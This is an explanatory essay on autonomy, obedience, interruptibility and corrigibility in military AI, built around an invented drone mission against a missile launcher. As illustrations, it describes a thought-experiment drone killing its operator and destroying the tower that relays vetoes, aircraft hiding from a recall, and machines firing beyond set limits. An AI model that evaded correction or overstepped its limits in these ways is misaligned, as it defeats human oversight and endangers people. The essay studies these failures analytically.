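# Capability, obedience and corrigibility in military AI: why the properties conflict

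## What do armed forces want from an autonomous system?

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, such as landmines, which go off when something presses on them, and the guns on many warships that track and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves. Newer, more capable kinds include loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Their makers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise the target.

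Armed forces want autonomy largely because enemies can jam radio links. A drone flown by radio is of little use once its signal is blocked, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, presents autonomous weapons as a possible way to operate where communications are poor or absent. Forces also want speed, since nobody can aim by hand at a dozen missiles arriving together. And a force that wants to send up hundreds of cheap aircraft rarely has a pilot for each. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command, under a four-star officer, to supply American forces with autonomous and robotic systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, which reported the announcement, also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties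 in Ukraine, a figure that covers all drones, not only autonomous ones.

### Weapons, remote control and advice

The definition above is close to the official ones. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses much the same words, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also explains how such a weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. If the measurements match a stored "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, the weapon applies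 force.

None of that requires AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which seeks out enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, has done it since about 1990. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, cites the Phalanx, an anti-missile system on many navies' ships, as another autonomous weapon long in service.

People often confuse remotely piloted drones with autonomous weapons because neither has anyone aboard, but a person on the ground flies the drone and chooses what it will hit. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were close to being purely remotely piloted. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay on the US law and policy site Just Security, human operators largely piloted these munitions and gave up control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could keep following a target the operator had already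 picked. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that a person has chosen, or finding its own way there, does not make a weapon autonomous.

Advisory software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans, and officers decide what to do with the output. The best-known example is Project Maven, an American system already in service. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list it among command software for targeting and summarising reports. The ICRC treats such tools as a separate concern from autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply the same scrutiny to both wherever AI contributes to a decision to kill, arguing that software can shape such a decision without carrying it out.

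Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses its own actions after activation, without further human input. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that autonomy comes in degrees. For example, a drone may navigate alone for hours and still wait for a person to choose its target.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches and can halt it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no one overseeing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), an earlier edition of the same briefing, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous,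 operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted of the directive's first version, so a weapon can have a human on the loop and still count as autonomous. Human Rights Watch calls a weapon fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Supervision is the norm in current practice, with mines the main exception. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by an operator who can intervene, and that armed forces use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out.

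The same aircraft can also move between categories without any change to its hardware. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can run a whole mission alone while someone supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on what its users let it do as well as on what it can do. This makes it difficult for outsiders to judge how autonomously a weapon acted. A United Nations report of 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes.

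It is also unclear what "selected" means. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's wording leaves open whether the operator has selected a lone tank that the drones find under the trees.

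Discussions of keeping humans in the loop draw on a broader standard, *meaningful human control*, which requires humans to keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force. Nobody has settled how much is enough. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN's expert group on these weapons has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They object that the older phrase is based on the assumption that machines have little autonomy and humans manage them minute by minute.

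### The properties, one at a time

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued in June 2026, tells US security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance when conditions change, even beyond those its designers intended. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and they can monitor a controllable system and take corrective action.

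These requirements are hard to object to, but they are worded broadly, and some terms combine properties that a system can have separately. For example, a supervisor can take corrective action only if the order reaches the machine and the machine does nothing to defeat it. Those are different engineering problems, so it helps to use narrower terms.

*Capability* is how well a system achieves its task across the situations it may meet. Two parts of it matter most here.

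*Situational understanding* is a correct picture of what is happening, what it means for the mission and what is likely to follow. It includes recognising a lorry and, which is harder, grasping that the lorry is carrying wounded soldiers or that its crew is trying to surrender. A force whose machines lack this understanding attacks the wrong things and may not find out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They call the general weakness brittleness, meaning that performance drops quickly outside the conditions of the training data, sometimes because of differences that a human would think irrelevant. Operators can miss the drop because they cannot easily inspect how the model reached its answer.

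*Adaptability* is the ability to change method when circumstances differ from those planned for. In war they usually do, because the enemy uses decoys, jamming, false signals and movement to make them differ. A weapon that cannot adapt is useful only until the enemy learns its routine.

*Predictability* is the degree to which commanders can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. It differs from performing well, since a gun that always shoots a metre to the left is perfectly predictable. Unpredictability creates both legal and practical problems. The ICRC holds that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful and answer for that judgement. A commander who cannot say what the weapon is likely to strike has little basis for judging. Neighbouring units also have to know where the machine will go and what it might fire at.

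*Obedience* means doing what a legitimate superior has ordered, whether by following the letter of the order or its intent. Suppose a sentry has orders to let no vehicle through the gate, and an ambulance arrives for a wounded man inside. The sentry obeys the letter of the order if he turns the ambulance away, and its intent if he lets it in because the order was meant to keep attackers out. Armed forces formally set out the purpose and desired end state of an operation in a short statement called the *commander's intent*, which is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. *Mission command*, in which superiors say what is to be achieved and why while subordinates decide how, depends on this statement.

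Armed forces need an autonomous system to obey the letter of an order, because otherwise the order's limits on area, time and targets have no effect. They also need it to obey the order's intent, because a system that follows only the wording can do something the commander didn't want. Wood connects this second failure to what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the problem of getting a system to do what people say in a way that also fits their underlying goals and values.

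*Interruptibility* is the property that an authorised stop or recall order can reach the system and take effect in time. Jamming can block the order, or the order can arrive too late, after a missile has been launched. The order must be authorised because an enemy who could forge one could call off an attack. Without interruptibility, a force cannot call off a mistaken attack, or hold fire when a ceasefire begins or a school bus drives into view.

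*Corrigibility*, a term from AI safety research, is a system's disposition to accept, and not work against, being stopped, corrected or changed by those with authority over it. People easily confuse it with interruptibility. A landmine shows the difference. An ordinary mine is not interruptible, because no signal can disarm it once someone has buried and armed it, but nothing in it works against the engineer who comes to dig it up.

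A system can be interruptible without being corrigible, as in a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told in 2023. A drone earns points for destroying air defence sites, and a human operator can veto its strikes. The drone kills the operator. When instructed not to do that, it destroys the control tower that relays the veto. Newspapers reported this as a real simulation, but the Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton explained that he had meant a thought experiment. The story is therefore not evidence about any actual machine, but it illustrates the difference between the two properties. The drone attacks the source of the veto because the veto works, so a better radio would not have helped. Engineers improve interruptibility with communications, switches and procedures, but corrigibility depends on what the system's objectives and training lead it to do about those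 switches. Without corrigibility, the force cannot count on any of its means of correction, because the machine may act to get round them.

### The launcher mission

An invented case makes these definitions easier to apply. It depicts no real unit, aircraft or battle.

A convoy has to travel within range of a mobile enemy missile launcher, carried on a lorry. The commander sends four uncrewed aircraft to find the launcher and destroy it inside a set area by 18:00. The aircraft search on their own and need no further approval to fire, but a supervisor watches them and can recall them until they fire. They are therefore autonomous weapons with a human on the loop. The letter of the order specifies a target, an area and a deadline, while its intent is to protect the convoy.

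| Property | How it could fail in the launcher mission |
|---|---|
| Situational understanding | The aircraft take a crane lorry for the launcher and destroy it. |
| Adaptability | The launcher hides in a wood. The aircraft keep flying the planned search pattern over the road until 18:00. |
| Predictability | The commander cannot say beforehand whether the aircraft would fire at a launcher parked beside houses. |
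| Obedience to the letter | The launcher drives out of the set area, and the aircraft follow and attack it there. |
| Obedience to intent | The convoy turns back at 17:30 and is safe. The aircraft, which have received this news, attack anyway because the order still names the launcher. |
| Interruptibility | The supervisor sends a recall at 17:50, but jamming blocks it, and the aircraft fire at 17:52. |
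| Corrigibility | The aircraft drop behind a ridge where no recall can reach them, because a recall would keep them from destroying the launcher. |

A commander would want to rule out every failure in the right-hand column, and each property in the left-hand column is reasonable to demand on its own. The open question is which of these properties a single system can have together.

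## Can a machine carry out a commander's intent and not just the order?

Armies faced the gap between an order's wording and its purpose long before they had machines to command. Many deal with it through mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates. If an autonomous weapon could carry out orders given this way, it might be both adaptable and obedient.

### Where mission command comes from

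Soldiers also know mission command by its German name, *Auftragstaktik* (mission-type tactics), and most accounts trace it to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Ryan, in *Initiative and Intent*, dates the pressure behind it to the eighteenth century, when battlefields became faster and more dispersed and commanders had to let others decide. The Prussians had little choice, because the communications of the time made it unrealistic to give explicit orders throughout a battle (Hill and Niemi, *The Trouble with Mission Command*, 2017).

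Plans also fail for reasons that better communication can't fix. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who held that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Devitt's modern example is the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

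NATO has since made mission command its overarching command philosophy, though its members practise it very differently. The US Army breaks it into seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance (Jensen and Kwon, 2025, *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*).

The most important concept here is *disciplined initiative*, which means acting on one's own judgement when the plan no longer serves its purpose, while staying within the commander's limits. Australian doctrine makes this a duty, so a subordinate who sticks to a plan that has stopped making sense has failed in that duty. But a lieutenant who is free to abandon the planned route is still not allowed to cross the boundary with the neighbouring unit, because the commander may know something about the other side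 that the lieutenant doesn't.

Delegation is not always the better way to fight. Hill and Niemi object to treating mission command as the default. They point to the Macedonian phalanx, which would have fallen apart if its men had made independent decisions. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can act in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far behind it.

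### When the order outlives its purpose

Suppose the convoy in the launcher mission turns back at 17:30. Headquarters announces this to every unit in the area, including the four aircraft, but the staff are busy rerouting lorries and nobody cancels the strike. At 17:40 the aircraft find the launcher, inside the set area and 20 minutes before the deadline.

A system that follows the order literally will fire on the launcher, killing its crew and using munitions to protect a convoy that has already turned back. This can happen without any malfunction. The order didn't cover the convoy turning back because nobody expected it to, and a commander can't write a clause for every such event.

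A human pilot who had heard that the convoy was safe would query the order or, if no one answered, think about what the commander wanted. The commander wanted to keep the convoy safe, so the pilot would have good reason to hold fire. This disciplined initiative requires the pilot to connect news about the convoy with an order about something else.

Reasoning from the purpose can also go wrong. Suppose instead that the convoy is still on the road and the launcher drives out of the set area at 17:50. Pursuing it would now serve the order's purpose. But the commander may have set the boundary because a friendly patrol is on the far side, in which case an aircraft that accounts only for the convoy will fire into the patrol's position. So when intent and wording differ, a machine has to work out which parts of the order describe how to achieve the purpose and which limit how it may be achieved,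 rather than always following the intent.

### How good does the interpreter have to be?

Interpreting a commander's intent is worth the risk only if it leads to the right action more often than following the letter of the order. Let *d* be the probability that events depart from the plan so that the letter becomes the wrong thing to follow. A system that always follows the letter then acts rightly in 1 − *d* of missions. A system that interprets the intent, and is right with probability *q*, does better only if *q* is greater than 1 − *d*. It has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time if events depart from the plan in 5 per cent of missions, but only more than 70 per cent of the time if they do so in 30 per cent.

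The table compares the two for an interpreter that is right in 80 per cent of missions.

| Missions in which events depart from the plan | Letter-follower acts rightly | Interpreter acts rightly | Better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 95 | 80 | Letter, 15 |
| 10 in 100 | 90 | 80 | Letter, 10 |
| 20 in 100 | 80 | 80 | Equal |
| 30 in 100 | 70 | 80 | Interpreter, 10 |
| 50 in 100 | 50 | 80 | Interpreter, 30 |

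Although the interpreter is a liability when things go to plan, its initiative helps most in disorder, which is also when radio links fail and the commander can check it least. The table favours the interpreter by keeping its accuracy at 80 per cent throughout. Decoys, smoke and false signals make plans fail and also make situations harder to read. If the interpreter's accuracy fell to 60 per cent when *d* rose to 30 per cent, following the letter of the order would still do better, by 70 per cent to 60.

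In another respect the arithmetic is too harsh on the interpreter. A good officer follows an order until there is a reason not to, rather than reinterpreting every one. So it helps to split *q* in two. Let *f* be the share of sound plans that the interpreter wrongly departs from, and *r* the share of broken plans that it puts right. Interpreting orders then works better than following them to the letter if *d* × *r* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *f*. With *d* at 5 per cent, *r* has to be more than 19 times *f*. A cautious machine that wrongly abandons only 1 per cent of sound plans would need to rescue just over 19 per cent of the broken ones, so it can be worth having even if it is poor at improvising.

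Suppose wrongly departing from an order does ten times the harm of wrongly sticking to it, as it might if the departure kills friendly troops. With *d* at 5 per cent, even an interpreter that rescued every broken plan would do less harm than a machine that always followed orders only if it departed from fewer than about one sound plan in 190. This is a reason to give a machine more discretion over some acts than others. A commander could let the aircraft hold fire on their own judgement but never attack outside the area. Even the freedom to hold fire carries a risk, since an enemy who can fake the news that the convoy has turned back can save the launcher.

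### Rating machines as subordinates

In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), Bunker assessed which principles of mission command a machine could meet. He observed that military theorists had never imagined armed robots and had designed mission command solely for humans. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which published the paper, quotes him as saying that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues re-rated six of the principles and raised the ratings of four.

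| Principle | Bunker's rating, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues' rating, 2026 | Reason for the 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A machine cannot trust a human, though the commander can gain confidence in the machine. |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes ("functional confidence") | The machine can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the intent. |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent supplies objectives and constraints for the machine's planning. |
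| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | The orders fix the result and the limits but leave the method open. |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes ("functionally bounded") | The machine can combine basic actions to solve a problem that nobody programmed it for. |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | The machine can quantify risks and compare options. |

Bunker also gave machines a yes for competence, which the later authors left out of their comparison.

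Much of the argument for the new ratings comes from a fictional scenario. A loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out an evacuation by air, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, whose software the army has trained and certified for such missions. The commander explains aloud what the vehicle must achieve and why. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track that debris may block, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander chooses the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, report back if its exposure rises above the normal limits, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the mission back and sets off.

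The ground is dry and the vehicle raises more dust than predicted, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, which is within its authority. It then reaches a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7 per cent. It reports this to the commander, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. Partway along, the commander receives the news, notes that the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold for the sake of the mission, and approves the detour. The soldier reaches the hospital.

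The story describes the desired behaviour well, in more detail than most writing on the subject. It cannot show that a machine is capable of that behaviour, because the authors invented the vehicle's good judgement. The judgement is also easy, because the casualty is stable, the detour is short, and the commander can still order the vehicle back.

The same reasoning gives a much worse result in the launcher mission. The launcher crosses the boundary, and the aircraft ask for permission to follow but get no answer. They conclude that the commander cares most about the convoy, so they fire outside the set area. Like the ground vehicle, they have exceeded a limit for the sake of the mission after failing to reach the commander, but nobody can approve or forbid a missile strike halfway through. The vehicle's decision was acceptable because its 5 per cent limit was soft. A commander could mark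 each limit in an order as soft or firm, but that would help only with limits the commander thought to include.

Two of the ratings also look too high given the authors' own evidence. They give shared understanding a yes, yet they report that researchers have measured only the human side, with questionnaires, and that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined the machine's side. The other rating concerns risk, but in the vignette the vehicle calculates the risks and the commander accepts them.

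### Trust in one direction

Nobody in this debate claims that a machine can trust its commander. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), a monograph by a US Air Force major, recommends applying all seven principles to autonomous weapons and treats trust as central, but it focuses on people's trust in the machine. It cites a survey in which troops who direct air strikes from the ground considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer drones.

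Whether a machine needs to trust its commander depends on what trust does between humans. Trust lets a commander delegate without watching, and a record of reliable performance might support that for a machine too. It also makes subordinates willing to take risks, because they believe the commander will stand by them if an honest decision turns out badly, but a machine doesn't need that encouragement. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that one-way trust, from commander to machine, may be enough for a mission like the evacuation, provided that the machine is reliable and humans keep oversight of it.

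Human subordinates who trust their commander also admit when they haven't understood an order, and they object when it seems mistaken or wrong. The vehicle in the vignette repeats its orders back, which catches some misunderstandings but would miss cases where it repeats the words correctly and takes them to mean the wrong thing.

People may also see a bond where there is none. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, makes it favour the most familiar beacon. The soldiers decide that it's fond of him and treat it like a military dog. Their confidence in the vehicle has no connection with what it will do under fire.

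### Vague intentions and abstract rules

The commander's intent in the launcher example was less clear than the example assumed. Once the convoy has turned back, "protect the convoy" no longer gives a reason for the strike, but it doesn't rule the strike out. The commander might still want the launcher destroyed because it could threaten another convoy tomorrow, or might prefer to save the munitions.

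Human officers also struggle with commander's intent. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, collected US officers' descriptions of it and found that some contradicted each other. One officer thought it should have two elements and another thought five; one wanted a structured process and another an informal one. A longer statement isn't necessarily clearer. Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, describes company commanders who put so much guidance under the heading of intent that it became hard to distinguish from the plan, and their missions suffered.

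Shattuck also reports a test in four battalions. The battalion commanders read two situation reports and explained how they expected their company commanders to respond. Four company commanders in each battalion then gave their responses. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, and three of the 17 were coincidences.

This result makes it hard to believe that a machine will reliably infer a commander's intent from a few sentences, when officers of the same army manage it about half the time. But it also lowers the standard that the machine has to meet. If the reports represent missions in which the plan has broken down, *r* was 53 per cent. With *d* at 30 per cent, a machine only as good as those officers would outperform one that followed orders to the letter, provided it wrongly departed from fewer than about 23 per cent of sound plans.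 With *d* at 5 per cent, the limit is just under 3 per cent. Comparing averages leaves out the danger that four aircraft running the same software are likely to make the same mistake together, whereas 16 company commanders will misread an order in different ways.

Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could express intent to a swarm if the soldier and the swarm's software shared a set of reference points. Officers acquire theirs through map exercises, wargames and visits to old battlefields, until a brief phrase reminds them all of the same case. Jensen and Kwon want the army to record these reference points as data that machines can use. The proposal is sensible, and it shows how much of an intent statement's meaning isn't in its text.

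Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy, doubts in *LAWS and the Law* that this kind of knowledge is easy to build into a machine. He writes about the laws of war, but his argument applies to any abstract instruction, including a commander's intent. He points out that a computer command names an exact condition and action, while a moral principle may cover countless situations. Most laws fall somewhere in between, and some forbid while others permit.

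The wording of the laws of war is vague. They require "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in naval and air operations, a rule that can be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything, depending on how strictly "reasonable" is read.

Schieman's third difficulty, which he calls global reasoning, is the most serious for a machine with a mission. People don't apply rules one at a time. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross. In counter-insurgency campaigns, local rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be carrying the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. To judge such a case, a soldier has to weigh the treaty, its purpose, the local rule and the enemy's habits together. The aircraft hunting the launcher would likewise have to weigh the convoy's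 safety against the boundary, the rules of engagement and whatever else is near the target.

Schieman considers the objection that commanders need machines that *comply* with the rules, and that it may not matter whether a machine *follows* them in the philosopher's sense of accepting a rule and acting because of it. He has some sympathy with this, but he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct learns only something that closely resembles the law. It might learn that one doesn't target civilians, other things being equal, when the actual rule has no such qualification. Nobody can inspect the trained model well enough to be sure which version it has learned.

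Schieman wrote when ChatGPT was new, and he acknowledged that machines might overcome these difficulties sooner than anyone expected. Language models have since become much better at interpreting loosely worded instructions, so his point about vagueness is weaker now. His point about compliance is harder to dismiss, because a machine's record of compliance comes mostly from situations that resemble its training and tests, whereas a commander relies on intent in situations that nobody prepared for.

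### Deciding in advance

Devitt's approach requires less of the machine. She starts from the problem that people cannot properly supervise some systems while they operate. A cyber defence may act too fast to follow, a swarm may do too many things at once, and a submarine drone may do so little for weeks that its supervisor stops paying attention. Devitt therefore has people make their decisions beforehand, as in an advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

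The military version is an *advance control directive*. Before the mission, a commander works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that people can judge each decision at a human pace. The commander then signs a directive that authorises certain actions under certain conditions. Devitt suggests nine headings for the directive, including the conditions in which the system works, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and who is accountable for what. The system keeps a record and sends it when communications resume.

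For the launcher mission, such a directive might require the aircraft to hold fire and return if the convoy turns back, and to track the launcher without attacking if it leaves the area. In the earlier arithmetic, this lowers *d* and does not change *q*. Suppose events depart from the basic plan in 30 per cent of missions and the directive provides correctly for two-thirds of those. A machine that follows the directive to the letter is then right 90 per cent of the time, and an interpreter would have to be right more often than that to be worth using.

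The figure is valid only if the machine can tell which situation it's in. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports with 95 per cent confidence that it sees an enemy truck, when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs to deceive it. If the enemy learns which conditions make the aircraft hold fire, they will try to imitate those conditions.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent isn't encouraging either. Advance care directives have helped some groups, such as patients with dementia, but much of the evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few families and doctors discuss the possibilities in enough depth. War is at least as hard to foresee. Devitt answers that engineers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind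 about the agreement.

That is an advantage, but it makes the directive a very long order rather than a form of mission command. Devitt expects orders to machines to spell out far more options and decision paths than orders to humans, who need room to interpret. A detailed order is easy to confuse with mission command. In a paper summarised in T2COM's *Mission Command*, a US Army list of officers' research papers, Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele proposes giving swarms "mission-type orders" in the form of pre-programmed mission profiles or AI-enhanced algorithms. However many branches a pre-programmed profile has, the machine still chooses among methods that somebody has already written down.

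### Does command replace control?

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the standard of meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*, in which a machine acts on its own within the bounds of a human commander's intent. They took the phrase from Devitt, who based it on the signed directive, but they base it on mission command. Humans would keep responsibility for the mission, but the machine could divide it up and pass the parts to other machines.

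Critics of human control, which they understand as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, have three main objections. A weapon that needs constant supervision relies on a communications link that the enemy can attack. Waiting for a human loses the advantage of the machine's speed. And armies already assign responsibility through command, so a commander can answer for a machine's mission without steering it.

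The first two complaints show that supervision is sometimes impossible or expensive, but it doesn't follow that a weapon should proceed without it. Devitt reports that the ICRC would require effective supervision and the means to deactivate the weapon in time. A force that accepted these conditions would not deploy the weapon when it could not meet them.

The command model also keeps more elements of human control than its name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues list four that recur in definitions of meaningful human control: trained and well-informed operators, a means of intervening in time, thorough testing for predictable behaviour, and clear accountability. Their model includes training, accountability and testing that certifies the limits within which the machine may act. It gives up only the constant ability to intervene, and partly replaces that by requiring the vehicle to report and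 ask for guidance. They also list "communication, communication, and communication" as a requirement, although failing communications are one of their reasons for moving from control to command.

Meaningful human command differs in practice from meaningful human control because it moves most of the human influence to before the machine sets out, which changes what a force has to write, test and rehearse. But it does not make the machine better at interpreting the commander's intent. If the aircraft misinterpret what the convoy's return means for their order, they will fire at the launcher under either standard.

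It may also change which human is in command. Hill and Niemi predict that in a fast, closely coordinated swarm, no on-scene officer could process information quickly enough to make a useful adjustment, so meaningful control will move up to higher headquarters. In T2COM's summary, Captain Stephanie Albanese similarly warns that senior commanders may stop delegating once they see the same live data as their subordinates. An army could then give its machines more initiative than it gives its junior officers.

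The complaint about responsibility is the hardest to settle. Command works between humans partly because subordinates answer for their own decisions. A machine can't, so the commander bears all the responsibility. Devitt holds that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they could reasonably have foreseen its consequences. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine's actions may not be predictable in every circumstance, and aim instead to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences. A commander who sends out such a machine may have to answer for an attack he could not have foreseen.

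## Why is an adaptable system harder to predict?

A commander who has to answer for a machine's attacks needs to foresee them. That gets harder the more the machine adapts, because each circumstance it responds to is another thing the commander has to know in advance. If the four aircraft hunting the launcher fly a fixed search pattern, the commander can work out from the plan where each will be at 17:20. If they decide where to search based on what they find on the way, such as dust, tyre tracks or a radio signal, the commander would have to know what they will find and how their sensors will register it to predict their positions.

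### Reliable, foreseeable or understood

People who call a weapon predictable may mean that it performs reliably, that they can foresee its individual actions, or that they understand why it acts as it does. A weapon can have one of these qualities and lack another. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the anti-personnel landmine as an example. A good mine is reliable and its trigger is well understood, but whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when. The user of a radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy likewise doesn't know which radar it will hit or whether there are civilians nearby.

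Conversely, an image-recognition program may label 99 photographs in 100 correctly although nobody can explain how. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, sums up the common view that military AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. The reasons matter because a commander who knows why the aircraft ignored a lorry yesterday can judge whether they would ignore a similar one tomorrow. The reasons may also matter legally. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, meaning able to tell military targets from civilians, if nobody can explain its outcome.

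All three qualities come in degrees. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* points out that nothing except a law of physics is absolutely predictable.

### How adaptation weakens each one

Engineers who write rules for a machine can read them. An older air defence gun, for example, fires if an object approaches within a range of speeds and along a path that its makers chose. Machine learning replaces such rules with a model that the software builds from examples or by trial and error, and the developers don't know exactly what it has learned. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose designers rewarded it for walking with as little foot contact with the ground as possible. It flipped over and walked on its elbows, which the designers had not foreseen, though they could see afterwards why it worked.

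Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, notes that a deep neural network calculates with tens of millions of parameters, which no human can follow. Such networks are also brittle. When researchers put small stickers on a stop sign, image-recognition systems used in self-driving cars misclassified it as a speed limit sign. Written rules don't solve all of these problems. Schraagen points to the expert systems of the 1980s, which engineers filled with human knowledge by hand and which also failed outside a narrow range of problems. Technicians using one of them to diagnose faults had to guess what it was doing.

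A machine can become less predictable in new surroundings even if nothing inside it changes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon whose developers train it on scenes from many climates but test and adjust it only in temperate parts of Europe. The adjustments fit it more closely to Europe, so it may do worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical scenes. Operators who learned how it behaves on the European range will then have the wrong expectations. They may also be wrong about why it succeeded in Europe, if it was responding to some feature of European fields.

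Updates in service can make what operators and testers have learned about a system out of date. A supervisor who has watched 50 missions knows how the old version behaves, and perhaps why, but the new version may act differently in the same situation. Some systems also keep learning after release, so they change from day to day. The ICRC reports that most civilian developers stop training their systems before release because further training leads to more errors. It mentions a chatbot that learned from real-time data and soon expressed extremist views. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that software advising commanders may also drift over time in ways its operators cannot detect.

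Several machines working together can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the UN's disarmament research institute, warns of hidden interactions that create feedback loops, especially in swarms. In the launcher mission, one aircraft might see a crane lorry through smoke and report a possible launcher. A second aircraft, with a worse view, treats the report as evidence and adds its own weak agreement. The first counts that agreement as independent confirmation, and its confidence passes the level at which it may fire. Both aircraft have worked as designed, and a test of either alone would have found nothing wrong. The first aircraft's recording would not explain the attack either, because it would not show that the second aircraft had relied on the first one's report.

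### How much testing would be enough?

Testers can't try every situation a system might face. Suppose thirty yes-or-no features describe a scene, such as whether it is raining, whether a lorry is moving, and whether there is a house within 100 metres. These features have 2^30 possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A simulator running one per second would take about 34 years to run them all, and real scenes have far more than thirty features. The ICRC adds that testers cannot know what percentage of a system's possible outputs they have covered.

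Testers who can't try every situation can test a sample instead. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure about 4.9 per cent of the time. So after 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't claim a much lower rate. Dividing 3 by the failure rate they want to rule out gives roughly the number of failure-free trials they need for that level of confidence.

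| Failure rate to rule out, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed, with no failures | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
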